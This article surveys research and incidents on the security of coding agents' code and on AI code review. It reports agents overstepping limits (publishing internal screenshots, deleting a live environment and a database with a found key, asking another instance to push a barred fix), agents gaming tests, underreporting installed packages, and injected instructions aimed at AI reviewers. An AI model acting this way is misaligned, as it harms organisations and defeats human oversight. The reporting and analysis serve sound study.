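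Wu and colleagues picked difficult cases in which the original code contained a vulnerability, so the 25% doesn't estimate how often agents' everyday code is secure. The original code would have scored zero on the same tests, so the agents avoided mistakes that had already ended up in real software. The benchmark can't show whether agents are worse than people, because no group of programmers attempted the same tasks.

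#### Agents rarely apply rules that nobody has stated

How often the agents wrote secure code depended heavily on the type of weakness.

| What the code has to do | Attempts that worked and were secure |
|---|---|
| Use the computer's memory safely | 34.3% |
| Stop user input from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Let people reach only what they are allowed to | 18.3% |
| Refuse to fetch web addresses that it shouldn't | 2.4% |
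| Withhold information that it shouldn't reveal | 0.7% |

Using memory safely is part of writing code well, and the agent can find everything it needs for that in the code. Avoiding the weaknesses at the bottom requires knowing the policy on who may see what, which the description didn't include.

Suppose the owner of the membership site asks the agent to let members add a profile picture by pasting a link. The server has to fetch whatever address a member enters. If a member enters the address of a private page that only the server can reach, the server may fetch that page and show it to the member. To prevent this, somebody has to decide which addresses the server should refuse. The owner probably won't think of this, and the agents in the benchmark almost never dealt with it on their own.

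Wu and colleagues also repeated all the tasks on four of the models with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of code that both worked and was secure rose from about 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and to about 38% for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, with little change in how often the code worked. These models could evidently prevent some of the attacks but didn't unless asked. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly improved. Scores in the last two rows of the table stayed near the bottom, which makes sense because a general reminder doesn't specify the policy.

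More detailed requirements may make programs more secure but less likely to work. In a small test with an agent, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) found that explicit security requirements raised the share of correct programs that withstood attack from 70% to 83% with the FastAPI framework and from 75% to 84% with Flask. But the number of programs that were both correct and secure didn't rise (it went from 16 to 15 with FastAPI and from 18 to 16 with Flask). The percentages imply that about five fewer programs worked correctly with each framework.

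Newer models won't necessarily close the gap between writing code that works and writing code that is secure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compares several generations of models and points out that the gap can persist when models improve at both at a similar pace. Google's newest models didn't narrow it significantly when they had only one attempt at each task.

Changing the model also changes which flaws the code is likely to contain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall score in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, but each securely solved 18 or 19 tasks that no other model solved securely.

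### Invented packages and outdated versions

Models sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone finds out which fake package names a model tends to generate, registers a harmful package under one of them and waits for someone else to install it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on about 40,000 programming questions each. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and over half of these were one character away from the name of a real package.

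Attackers don't seem to have made much use of invented names so far. Of 2,282 such names, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep them from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

The models in Churilov's study answered directly, without an agent's tools. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error message and can correct itself, so invented names probably cause less trouble in agents' work than the rates of 3.6% to 5.0% suggest. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no such error.

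Outdated package versions are more common. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that called for a package without naming one. In runs where the agent used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 39% of the time.

These averages combine very different rates for different types of package. Both agents declared an outdated version in every run that involved GitHub Actions, a service for automated builds, and in no run with the main package collections for JavaScript and Python. In JavaScript and Python, agents normally install packages with a command that looks up the newest version. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 for a component that had reached version 7. Without the GitHub Actions runs, the rates fall to about 10%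 for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and agents sometimes had good reasons to choose one, such as compatibility with an old system. The newest version isn't always the safest either. For part of 31 March, for example, it was unsafe to install the latest version of axios. Some teams wait a few days before updating for this reason, which leaves them exposed to known flaws for a little longer.

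*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that when ten models had to name dependency versions themselves, they chose versions with at least one known vulnerability in 37% to 56% of tasks. The same few vulnerable versions came up across all ten models, which suggests that these choices come from shared training data.

### Does agents' code add more vulnerabilities to real projects?

Experiments show what agents write when left alone, but a developer may correct the code before it becomes part of a project. Three studies from 2026 compare agents' contributions to public projects with people's, and their results differ on which are safer.

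Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests from AIDev for eight kinds of suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, ran security scanners on the commits merged into 182 projects over 13 months. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, checked whether the package versions that agents and people added had flaws that were already publicly known.

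| | Kraishan | Xia and Miller | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2024 to July 2025 | May 2025 to May 2026 | The same set of agents' pull requests as Kraishan |
| What they counted | Pull requests with a suspicious pattern | Serious scanner findings per changed line | Added or updated packages with a known flaw |
| Agents | 2.9% | 1.51 times the rate for people | 2.46% |
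| People | 4.6% | | 1.64% |

Counting problems per line removes much of the apparent conflict between Kraishan's result and Xia and Miller's. Kraishan found only negligible differences per line between each agent's code and people's. Xia and Miller reported 14% more security findings per changed line in agents' commits, also a small difference, though the gap was larger for serious findings.

The rest may come from the methods. Kraishan's patterns cover eight types of weakness in three languages, while Xia and Miller used a general scanner with many more rules. Kraishan also included pull requests that projects later rejected. Over half of the agents' pull requests in Kraishan's analysis came from Codex, which had one of the lowest rates (2.5%). Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was several times larger than those of the other agents, and a longer change is more likely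 to contain a suspicious pattern. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of agents' merged bug fixes, likewise attributes most of the differences between agents to how much code they changed.

Xia and Miller's study is the better guide to recent practice because it runs to May 2026 and covers only merged code. But it relies on scanners, which give false alarms and miss the kind of unstated policy that Wu and colleagues tested. As in Awan's study, undeclared AI use may hide part of the difference between agents' code and people's code. Later security fixes are a more direct sign of real flaws. Agents' lines needed such fixes at 1.2 times the rate of people's lines, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

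In projects that merged more of their pull requests without review, agents' code needed more later changes relative to people's code. This measure was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of pull requests merged without review. This suggests that review helps but doesn't prove it, because projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

The difference in package versions is small in absolute terms, but the agents' choices were harder to fix. In 37% of the agents' cases, compared with 13% of people's, the project would have had to move to a new major version of the package, which often means changing the project's own code too. A safe version was already available in 87% of the agents' cases. These findings are all from agents of early and mid-2025, and Singla and colleagues caution that agents and people may have been working on different tasks.

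### When an agent's own choice causes the damage

Attackers can also take control of an agent by planting instructions in text that it reads, but the incidents below needed no attacker.

In September 2026, the security company Glow reported that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains how it happened. Developers had asked agents to change how something looked and to show the before and after in the pull request. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach pictures, so the agents created a public repository (a project page open to anyone), put the screenshots there and linked to them. Some of the screenshots showed customers' billing records and unreleased features.

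Glow repeated this in a lab and recorded the agent's explanation, which ended "so I created a new public repo". Glow is a security company, so it has an interest in finding alarming leaks, but the repositories were public and anyone could check them.

The human check failed during the run. Either the harness created the repository without asking, or a developer approved the command without thinking about the word "public". By the time anyone reviewed the pull request, the screenshots were already online. Reviewers were also unlikely to notice the problem, since they saw the pictures they expected and the public repository wasn't part of the diff. According to Glow, 93% of the cases were under employees' personal accounts, which their companies' security checks didn't cover.

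In the other incident, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was changing a live part of the company's cloud service when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) describes an interruption of about 13 hours to a tool that shows customers their costs. Amazon employees also told the newspaper about a second outage involving another of the company's AI tools. One of them said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

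Amazon rejects this account and blames misconfigured access controls. Both explanations can be true, because an agent with narrower permissions couldn't have deleted the environment, and an engineer who had seen the plan could have stopped it. The engineers had no later chance to review the decision, because the agent was changing a running system rather than proposing code in a pull request.

The details of a similar case, at a startup called PocketOS, are less certain. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports second-hand that an agent found a key in the code it was reading, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. If that is accurate, the human mistake came before the run, when somebody left a powerful key where the agent could find it.

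Nobody knows how common such incidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells products for controlling agents. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs that went well.

### Agents also find and fix flaws

In the study by Singla and colleagues, agents fixed 826 known vulnerabilities in packages and introduced 924, while people fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. Part of the difference may come from the work itself, since people often update packages specifically to remove a known flaw, whereas an agent may add one while building a feature.

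Agents also submit pull requests whose main purpose is to improve security. Projects merged 61.5% of these, compared with 79.2% of people's security pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). The gap for other pull requests was only about six percentage points. Reviewers seem to be more cautious with an agent's code when it affects security, although the agents' security fixes may have been worse.

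Models have become very good at finding flaws in existing software. Ong and Vikati mention Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg. This ability doesn't automatically make the code an agent writes more secure. A model searching for flaws has been told to think about attackers, but an agent asked to build a login page usually hasn't.

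AI tools that find flaws make it harder to judge new code by the number of vulnerabilities recorded each year. That number can rise because new code is worse, or because the tools find flaws that have been in older software for years. To show that new code is getting worse, researchers would have to count vulnerabilities by when the faulty code was written, not by when the flaw was found.

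## Can AI reviewers replace human ones?

Models that can find old flaws in OpenBSD can also read new pull requests, and AI reviewers already comment on many of them. Some engineers want to end human line-by-line review. Others want AI reviewers to comment while people decide, or want people to read only the changes where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Software that nobody reads

In July 2025, the security software company StrongDM set up a three-person team that would write no code by hand. McCarthy (2026), one of the company's founders, reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that people on the team don't review code either, and calls this arrangement a software factory.

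People specify what the software should do, and agents write it and keep revising it until it behaves correctly. Ordinary tests weren't enough to check this, because an agent could rewrite a test to match its code, or write a function that always returned "true". The team therefore uses scenarios, which are stories about a user, such as a new employee who needs access to the company's systems. It often keeps them outside the project, where the coding agent can't see them. A model judges each run of a scenario, and the team calculates a score:

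satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs

Agents also built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Jira, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading the real ones.

The programmer Simon Willison visited StrongDM's AI team in October 2025 and saw working demos. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) adds that the team later released about 32,000 lines of code for one of its programs. But neither account gives a defect rate, so outsiders can't tell how reliable this software is compared with software that people review. The method is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on running the models, and Willison finds the method far less interesting at that price.

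Scenarios could catch some of the membership site's problems. If a simulated member lost the connection while replacing a picture, the run would end with no picture and the model would mark it as a failure. But somebody has to think of the lost connection first, just as a reviewer would have to. Scenarios also test only what the software does, so a program with a poor internal structure can score as well as a well-structured one.

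That may matter less if agents can easily replace the structure. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team told Willison that he now favours rewriting software, provided it has good tests, and that his team was already using a version of the program Bun that had been rewritten in another language. Easy rewriting makes internal choices easier to reverse, but it doesn't help much with an interface other companies already use or pictures the site has already deleted.

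AAIF, a Linux Foundation body for AI agents, reports that the coding-agent company HumanLayer thinks factories of this kind will have to wait for much better ways to verify software.

### The argument for ending mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over review for most changes. Monperrus claims that agents can serve all the goals of review that Bacchelli and Bird identified, at lower cost. Agents can look for defects, enforce conventions, and explain a change to anyone who asks. As agents improve, fewer defects remain that only a person would catch, but a person's time costs as much as before. Monperrus also thinks that people can't keep up with agents' output, so human approval becomes a formality.

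He proposes that an independent agent review each change, and that a person step in when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky enough.

Monperrus's paper presents no new data, and some of its evidence is too weak to support its conclusion. It relies partly on agents' high scores on SWE-bench, where they fix reported issues in real projects. But fixing an issue is a different task from judging someone else's fix, and the scores are also too high. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 18.6% of the patches (small sets of code changes) that passed the tests in a carefully checked version of SWE-bench failed a stricter set of tests. For the claim that people approve agents' code without properly checking it, Monperrus cites a paper from 2015, before coding agents existed. Chen and Stratton, however, found that reviewers in companies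 requested changes more often after agents arrived.

Monperrus answers the objection that architecture needs human judgement by arguing that line-by-line review never protected architecture well. He thinks design documents and separate architecture reviews protect it better. Bacchelli and Bird's findings partly support him, since reviewers in their sample rarely commented on high-level defects. But a design document, like an agent's plan, leaves out details such as the order in which the program deletes and receives pictures.

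He also leaves some decisions to people, including new architecture, high-risk changes, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception could cover many cases, including the blank billing address on the shop's invoices.

### Should an AI reviewer comment or approve?

Anthropic released its internal review system to customers in March 2026. When someone opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank what remains. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the system reviewed nearly every pull request at the company but approved none of them, because approval was "still a human call".

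The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A one-line change would have broken login for a live service, and the engineer who wrote it said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed. The average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25.

Anthropic also says that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is a good sign, but the figure may not include incorrect findings that engineers ignored without marking.

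Clinton explains in a later article, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, that Claude now reviews and merges some of Anthropic's code by itself, rather than only commenting on it. The company sorts its code by risk, and some projects still require human approval for every change. Agents have to log their reasons for each approval, and people check a sample weighted toward the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer first works under supervision, while the security team tries to get malicious changes past it.

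Cat Wu of the Claude Code team described the same shift in July, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Each core part of Claude Code has a responsible engineer who still reviews every change to it, but Claude alone reviews many changes to the product's "outer layers". The team took more than six months to reach this point. It stopped human review of particular files once the AI reviewer seemed to be catching every issue in them, and it turned pull requests that had caused incidents into tests for the reviewer.

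This gradual approach is sensible, but the team can only judge the AI reviewer against problems that somebody found. A poor design decision that neither people nor agents noticed isn't counted, and it may not cause an incident for years. Once people stop reading those files, they can find examples of what the AI reviewer misses only in the sample they still check.

People at Anthropic have given different assessments of how well these reviewers catch bugs. Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying in June that reviews by several agents "catch pretty much every bug". Clinton estimates that the company's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had already got past earlier checks, so they were probably harder to catch than average, but they were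 also the ones that did damage.

GitHub lets customers decide whether an approval by its AI reviewer counts towards the number of approvals a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain folders, so a team could allow it for documentation but not for payments. Any new commit cancels the AI reviewer's approval.

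A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had also started letting Copilot automatically review pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent. A project that uses both features may be able to merge a change that one Copilot agent wrote and another approved. The approval would at least appear under Copilot's name, unlike those agents submitted through Manji's account.

The best sign that automatic approval can work comes from Intercom, a software company that approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Clinton reports that Intercom doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%, which would be about two-thirds less downtime per deployment (0.65 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.33). But Intercom may have improved its tests or other safeguards in the same period, and it presumably chose the safest changes for automatic approval. Anthropic also sells the tools its articles recommend.

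### Where human attention is worth most

Osmani thinks human review has become more valuable because code is now easy to produce but still hard to be confident in. In his view, how much of the code people read should depend on how much damage a mistake would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A developer working alone on a project without users can let AI review almost everything, while a team that handles payments should have someone who knows the payment system read the change.

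On his own open-source projects, Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests by risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the ones marked safe and reads the risky ones carefully, but he makes every merge decision himself. He would also leave it to people to decide whether a change is worth making.

This fits the evidence on design better than reading everything or nothing, but it depends on sorting the changes correctly. A one-line change can look harmless and still break a login, as happened at Anthropic. Most of LeadDev's respondents doubted that people sort changes reliably. If an agent does the sorting, a poor design decision that looks routine will get only a few minutes of review.

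### How many real defects do AI reviewers find?

Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All the patches had passed the ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the whole project and run code, and each reviewed every patch at three effort settings.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
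|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much less common. The models rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

Suppose that agents submit 100 patches that pass the tests and 17 of them are wrong, roughly the share among Django patches in the benchmark. Opus at high effort would accept about eight of the wrong ones. With the average false alarm rate, it would also accept about 76 of the 83 correct ones. Wrong patches would then make up about 9% of those accepted, down from 17% of those submitted. That is a worthwhile improvement for a review that costs around ten cents, but it doesn't justify merging patches without human review.

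The results may understate what the models can do. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test checks behaviour that the original issue may not require, so a reviewer who accepted one could have read the request correctly. Without those patches, the study does not clearly show that more effort helps. The experiment also used one reviewer with a general prompt, while Anthropic's system uses a team of agents and costs well over a hundred times as much per review. Two of the three researchers work at a company that builds an AI review tool, so they had little to gain from a poor result.

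*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 old pull requests that had each introduced a known defect into a public Python project. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. Judging the tool by its comments would therefore give a much better impression of it than counting the defects it missed. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and shouldn't decide what to merge.

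The models in that test are older than today's best, which would probably find more defects. Every defect had also got past whatever review the project gave it, so finding a third is better than it sounds. But the researchers removed defects that a model judged impossible to infer from the change itself, which excludes many faults like the misplaced product-catalog cache.

Neither study had people review the same code. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) offers a rough comparison from one team that had both people and AI review its pull requests. Cate, a former engineering manager, had agents extract 57 checks from the team's past review comments and apply them to about 500 recent pull requests. The agents found around 700 problems.

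| Type of problem | Raised by a person or an AI reviewer | Raised by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Needs judgement, such as how to measure performance | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 14% | 9% |
| Something an automated rule could catch | 10% | 5% |

AI reviewers therefore added a lot, even on problems that needed judgement. The median human reviewer raised about 20% of the problems in the pull requests they read. In 65 cases, a human reviewer objected to a problem in one pull request but let the same problem through in another.

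Most of the missed problems didn't seem to matter, at least at first. Of the 345 that the agents could trace, 20 were followed by a bug fix in the same lines, compared with about 17 expected for other new code. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most, and Cate points out that it can't measure the slower harm from an architectural mismatch. The agents could also see the old review comments while looking for problems, which probably inflated the 75% figure.

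AI reviewers don't all notice the same things. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one reviewer, and none by all four. Osmani concludes that teams should combine different tools. That makes sense if the findings were important, but it also means that any single tool missed most of what the others found. If many findings were trivial, the lack of overlap is weaker evidence that teams need several tools or that a single tool misses much that matters.

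### Is a model lenient towards its own code?

Suppose the agent that wrote the profile-picture feature also reviews it. It may approve the change because it recognises its own work, or because it still doesn't think of the failed upload. Reviewing it in a different session would solve only the first problem.

Models can be lenient when reviewing code that appears to be their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated a patch as more correct and less risky when the experiment presented it as theirs. They also approved insecure patches more often, especially when a patch appeared as their own earlier answer in the same conversation.

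The effect seems much weaker when nobody tells the model who wrote the code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two unlabelled solutions to short programming exercises. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's, 63% and 64% of the time. The paper attributes the remaining preference to surface features such as comments in the code. A team can probably avoid much of this bias by starting the reviewer in a new session and hiding the author's name.

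Shared blind spots are harder to remove. If a model usually leaves out a limit on login attempts, a fresh copy reviewing the code may also miss that the limit is absent. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and suggests using several different models. Clinton says Anthropic's review agents don't share blind spots, because each has a narrow task and its own context. That should help each agent focus, but agents running on the same model still have the same training. None of these studies measured how often a reviewer misses the mistakes its own model tends to make.

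AI review also gives attackers a new target. They could use a comment or other text in the code to hide an instruction to approve the change. Monperrus considers this problem unsolved.

### Why do developers reject AI reviewers' comments?

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, so these figures only roughly measure how many comments were useful.

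To find out why developers left other comments unresolved, the researchers read 470 discussions that had at least one human reply. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice after all, and four were unclear. In the remaining 352, the most common reason was that the code reflected an intentional design decision.

| Response to the AI reviewer | Discussions |
|---|---|
| The code was an intentional design decision | 112 (32%) |
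| The suggestion was incorrect | 67 (19%) |
| The developer disagreed with it or questioned it | 39 (11%) |
| It needed more discussion | 36 (10%) |
| Anything else, such as postponing or delegating the work | 98 (28%) |

For example, an AI reviewer suggested a different way to log a program's activity, and the developer answered that the program was meant to send its logs to Docker. In another project, an AI reviewer flagged an alert for disappearing too late, but the developer wanted that timing. These suggestions might have been good advice for another program. The AI reviewers didn't have the reasons behind these choices, and human reviewers often don't either when they read agents' code.

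Knowledge of the project seems to matter. Core developers cited an intentional decision as the reason for 36% of their rejections, compared with 25% for less active contributors. Less active contributors may make fewer such decisions, but they may also accept suggestions that a core developer would have known to reject.

The study can't show how common this reason is overall, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. Developers may be more willing to explain why they rejected a reasonable suggestion than to argue with an obviously incorrect one. If so, incorrect suggestions would be more common among the comments they ignored than among those they answered.

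AI reviewers can also introduce design decisions. Of the Copilot comments that developers resolved, 22% proposed a different approach, such as another algorithm or data structure. Developers resolved 76% of comments that included ready-made code, compared with 65% of those that didn't. If a developer accepts such a suggestion with a click, the AI's default choice can enter the code during review, and that developer may know even less about the alternatives than the original author did.

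### Who understands the code afterwards?

AI reviewers are best at finding defects and enforcing written conventions. They can review every pull request without getting tired. Even a reviewer that finds a third of the remaining defects is worth running if it wastes little of the developers' time.

Spreading knowledge is different, because it requires a person to learn something. Monperrus suggests that agents write an explanation for each change. These could well be better than a busy colleague's short comment, but somebody still has to read them. He accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and recommends pair programming and mentoring to compensate, which would use up some of the time saved.

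The care-referral company A Place for Mom has run into this problem. AAIF reports that the company's team merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months with the help of a ten-stage review by agents. Austin Brown, its principal engineer, calls the result "comprehension debt" because an engineer can deliver in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand it well enough to fix it in the middle of the night.

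People also remain accountable, whatever the merge rules allow. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that StrongDM's method makes it hard to trace a result to a responsible person, while existing legal frameworks assume that somebody looked at the work. Under the EU's product liability rules, a company can be liable for a defect even if nobody looked at the work. Inside the company, though, someone has to be able to explain the decision and change it.

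Agents can take on part of that work too. When an alert goes off at Anthropic, Claude reads the records, looks for the cause and sometimes writes a fix, but it isn't allowed to deploy it. After a model upgrade, the agent handling an incident contacted another Claude instance on its own initiative and asked it to push the fix, but a human review stopped the change.

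## How can engineers keep control of the decisions that matter?

Team rules, such as Anthropic's ban on Claude deploying its own fixes, are central to the causal theory of code review that Agarwal and colleagues propose. In their theory, whether coding agents make software better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review.

The theory links 26 factors, such as how much code is waiting for review, how closely reviewers read it, and how well the team understands its own program. Some of the links form loops. When agents submit more code than reviewers can handle, reviewers start to skim. They then learn less about the program, which makes them worse at judging the next change.

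Agarwal and colleagues built the theory from 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers worked out the causal links largely by hand. The theory is therefore based on what practitioners write about review, and early adopters and companies with something to sell write more than most. The researchers describe it as a proposal for others to test. It may also give too little weight to the models themselves, since some of the agent-written libraries that Orlanski and colleagues tested made programs worse than using no library.

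### Have the agent ask first

A team can influence a decision most easily before the agent writes any code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) introduces Aporia, an assistant that turns the open decisions in a request into yes/no questions.

The programmer types a goal into Aporia, such as adding access rules to a website that manages conference papers. Aporia reads the project and shows five questions at a time, each with arguments for both answers and links to relevant code. One question might be whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The programmer can answer yes and add that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either. Aporia keeps the answers in a list called the Decision Bank, where the programmer can edit them or add decisions that Aporia didn't raise. It also writes tests for each decision. Once the programmer is satisfied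 with the list, another agent writes the code and runs the tests.

Fourteen people tried Aporia, six of them professional engineers and the rest students. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, with both tools using the same model. Afterwards they described from memory the rules their program enforced, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. One participant wrote that unrelated users couldn't see anything, but the program let those users open the papers' PDFs.

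When people used Aporia, an average of 4.7% of the rules they described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% when they used Claude Code. After adjusting for task and session order, the researchers estimate that Aporia made such conflicts 79% less likely. With so few participants, the true reduction could plausibly be from 45% to 92%.

Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia and didn't report finding it more demanding. Some of that increase comes from counting every click on "yes" as a decision, and one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of the questions. Both assistants also wrote tests that were supposed to help participants check the result, but 11 of the 14 said they didn't always engage with them.

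Aporia is also limited to decisions that a test can check. On the membership site, it could ask whether to keep the old picture until the new one has arrived. It would have more trouble with the choice between a folder on the web server and a storage service, because the site behaves the same way with either until the owner adds a second server. Aporia can also fail to ask an important question, as can any agent that asks questions.

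Participants tended to want this kind of help for critical work or when they weren't sure what they wanted. For small edits with a clear goal, many preferred an ordinary agent.

### Approve a plan, and keep the reasons

Reading a plan takes less time than answering questions, but programmers can more easily miss a decision in a plan. A plan for the conference site might include a line about hiding reviewers' names from authors. The line is sensible, so the programmer might accept it without noticing that the site could also hide authors' names from reviewers. One participant in the Aporia study realised only when filling in the survey that they had approved Claude Code's plan too quickly.

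*Waypoint* (2026) points out that agents' plans contain many assumptions and details without indicating which need the developer's attention. It proposes a structured plan that the developer comments on part by part and the agent revises before coding. A team without such a tool could get some of the benefit by telling the agent to start every plan with the decisions that would be hard to reverse and to give at least one alternative for each.

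When alternatives are hard to compare on paper, an agent can build them. In *AI should help us produce better code*, Willison gives the example of choosing Redis for the activity feed of a busy website. An agent can write a simulation of the site, run a load test on it, and repeat this for several other products. Engineers used to skip such experiments because they took too long. A load test only shows whether a product is fast enough, so somebody still has to ask who will maintain it.

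Teams have long kept architecture decision records, short documents that usually give a decision, its context and its consequences. They preserve background that a reviewer can't find in the diff. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus-group study, participants used AI to write these records but insisted on human judgement for the reasons in them. This division of work is sensible because an agent can write a convincing justification for a database it chose by default.

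Few projects keep these records up. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) reports that about half of the repositories that use them contain only one to five. *Lore* adds that the records often go out of date and leave out smaller decisions, such as why a function handles errors the way it does. It proposes recording these smaller decisions in commit messages, which stay attached to the code they explain. A later agent can then search the messages before deleting a check that looks redundant.

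### Standing rules in instruction files

Some decisions come up in almost every task, and a team can settle them once in an instruction file. The software company Red Hat suggests rules such as requiring explicit approval for new dependencies and allowing database access through only one layer of the program. A database rule like that would have covered the product-catalog cache. Rules about dependencies limit what Konrad and colleagues call default configuration, but they do little about how an agent divides a task.

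Ghimire and Damian checked the accuracy of 3,602 such files in 3,346 public projects. The files described the projects' layout well. Of their 41,090 references to folders and files, only about 2.2% were actually wrong, similar to the 3.5% in READMEs, which introduce projects to human readers.

The rules were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian could check 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. The project's code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day somebody wrote them down. Nearly all of these violations were still there at the end of the study. The true share is probably higher, because a closer look at 40 rules that seemed to hold turned up five more violations.

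Most of the code that broke the rules was older than the instruction file. One project told agents not to import a certain data-handling package in its business code, which already imported it in 107 places. These rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. A new colleague who noticed the conflict between the file and the code would ask somebody about it, but an agent might not.

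Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such rules as goals. For example, a team could write that it is replacing the package, and that old files may keep using it for now but new files must not. For rules that matter, they recommend a linter, a program that checks code against rules.

Long instruction files also cause problems. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that put everything into one large AGENTS.md. The file left less room in the agent's context for the task, and people stopped maintaining it. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that direct the agent to more detailed documents. Similarly, research that Ghimire and Damian cite found that agents follow explicit instructions well, that prohibitions help most, and that project overviews don't help. Agents also follow instructions less closely as a session goes on.

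#### Does a rule about packages work?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on how well instruction files steer an agent's choice between installing a package and writing the code itself. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, published in June 2026, describes a plan for such an experiment. The results don't appear to be out as of early December 2026.

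The researchers will give Claude Code and Codex the same 25 programming stages in two languages under different settings. They have preregistered nine hypotheses. One is that agents comply more often with a prohibition than with a preference. Others concern lists of allowed or banned packages, and whether an agent required to ask for approval will raise the choice of library at all.

They will also measure whether agents report what they install:

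coverage = new packages that the agent names to the user ÷ new packages that its code uses

An agent that uses five new packages and mentions four would score 0.8. The researchers expect agents to score below 1 even when the instruction file tells them to list every package. If they are right, a team that relies on the agent's summary will miss some new packages, so it should have a program compare the package lists before and after the change.

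### Checks that stop a merge

Automatic checks suit decisions that a team has already made and wants applied to every change. An agent can overlook a rule in a text file, but if the project's settings require a check to pass, the agent can't merge a change that fails it.

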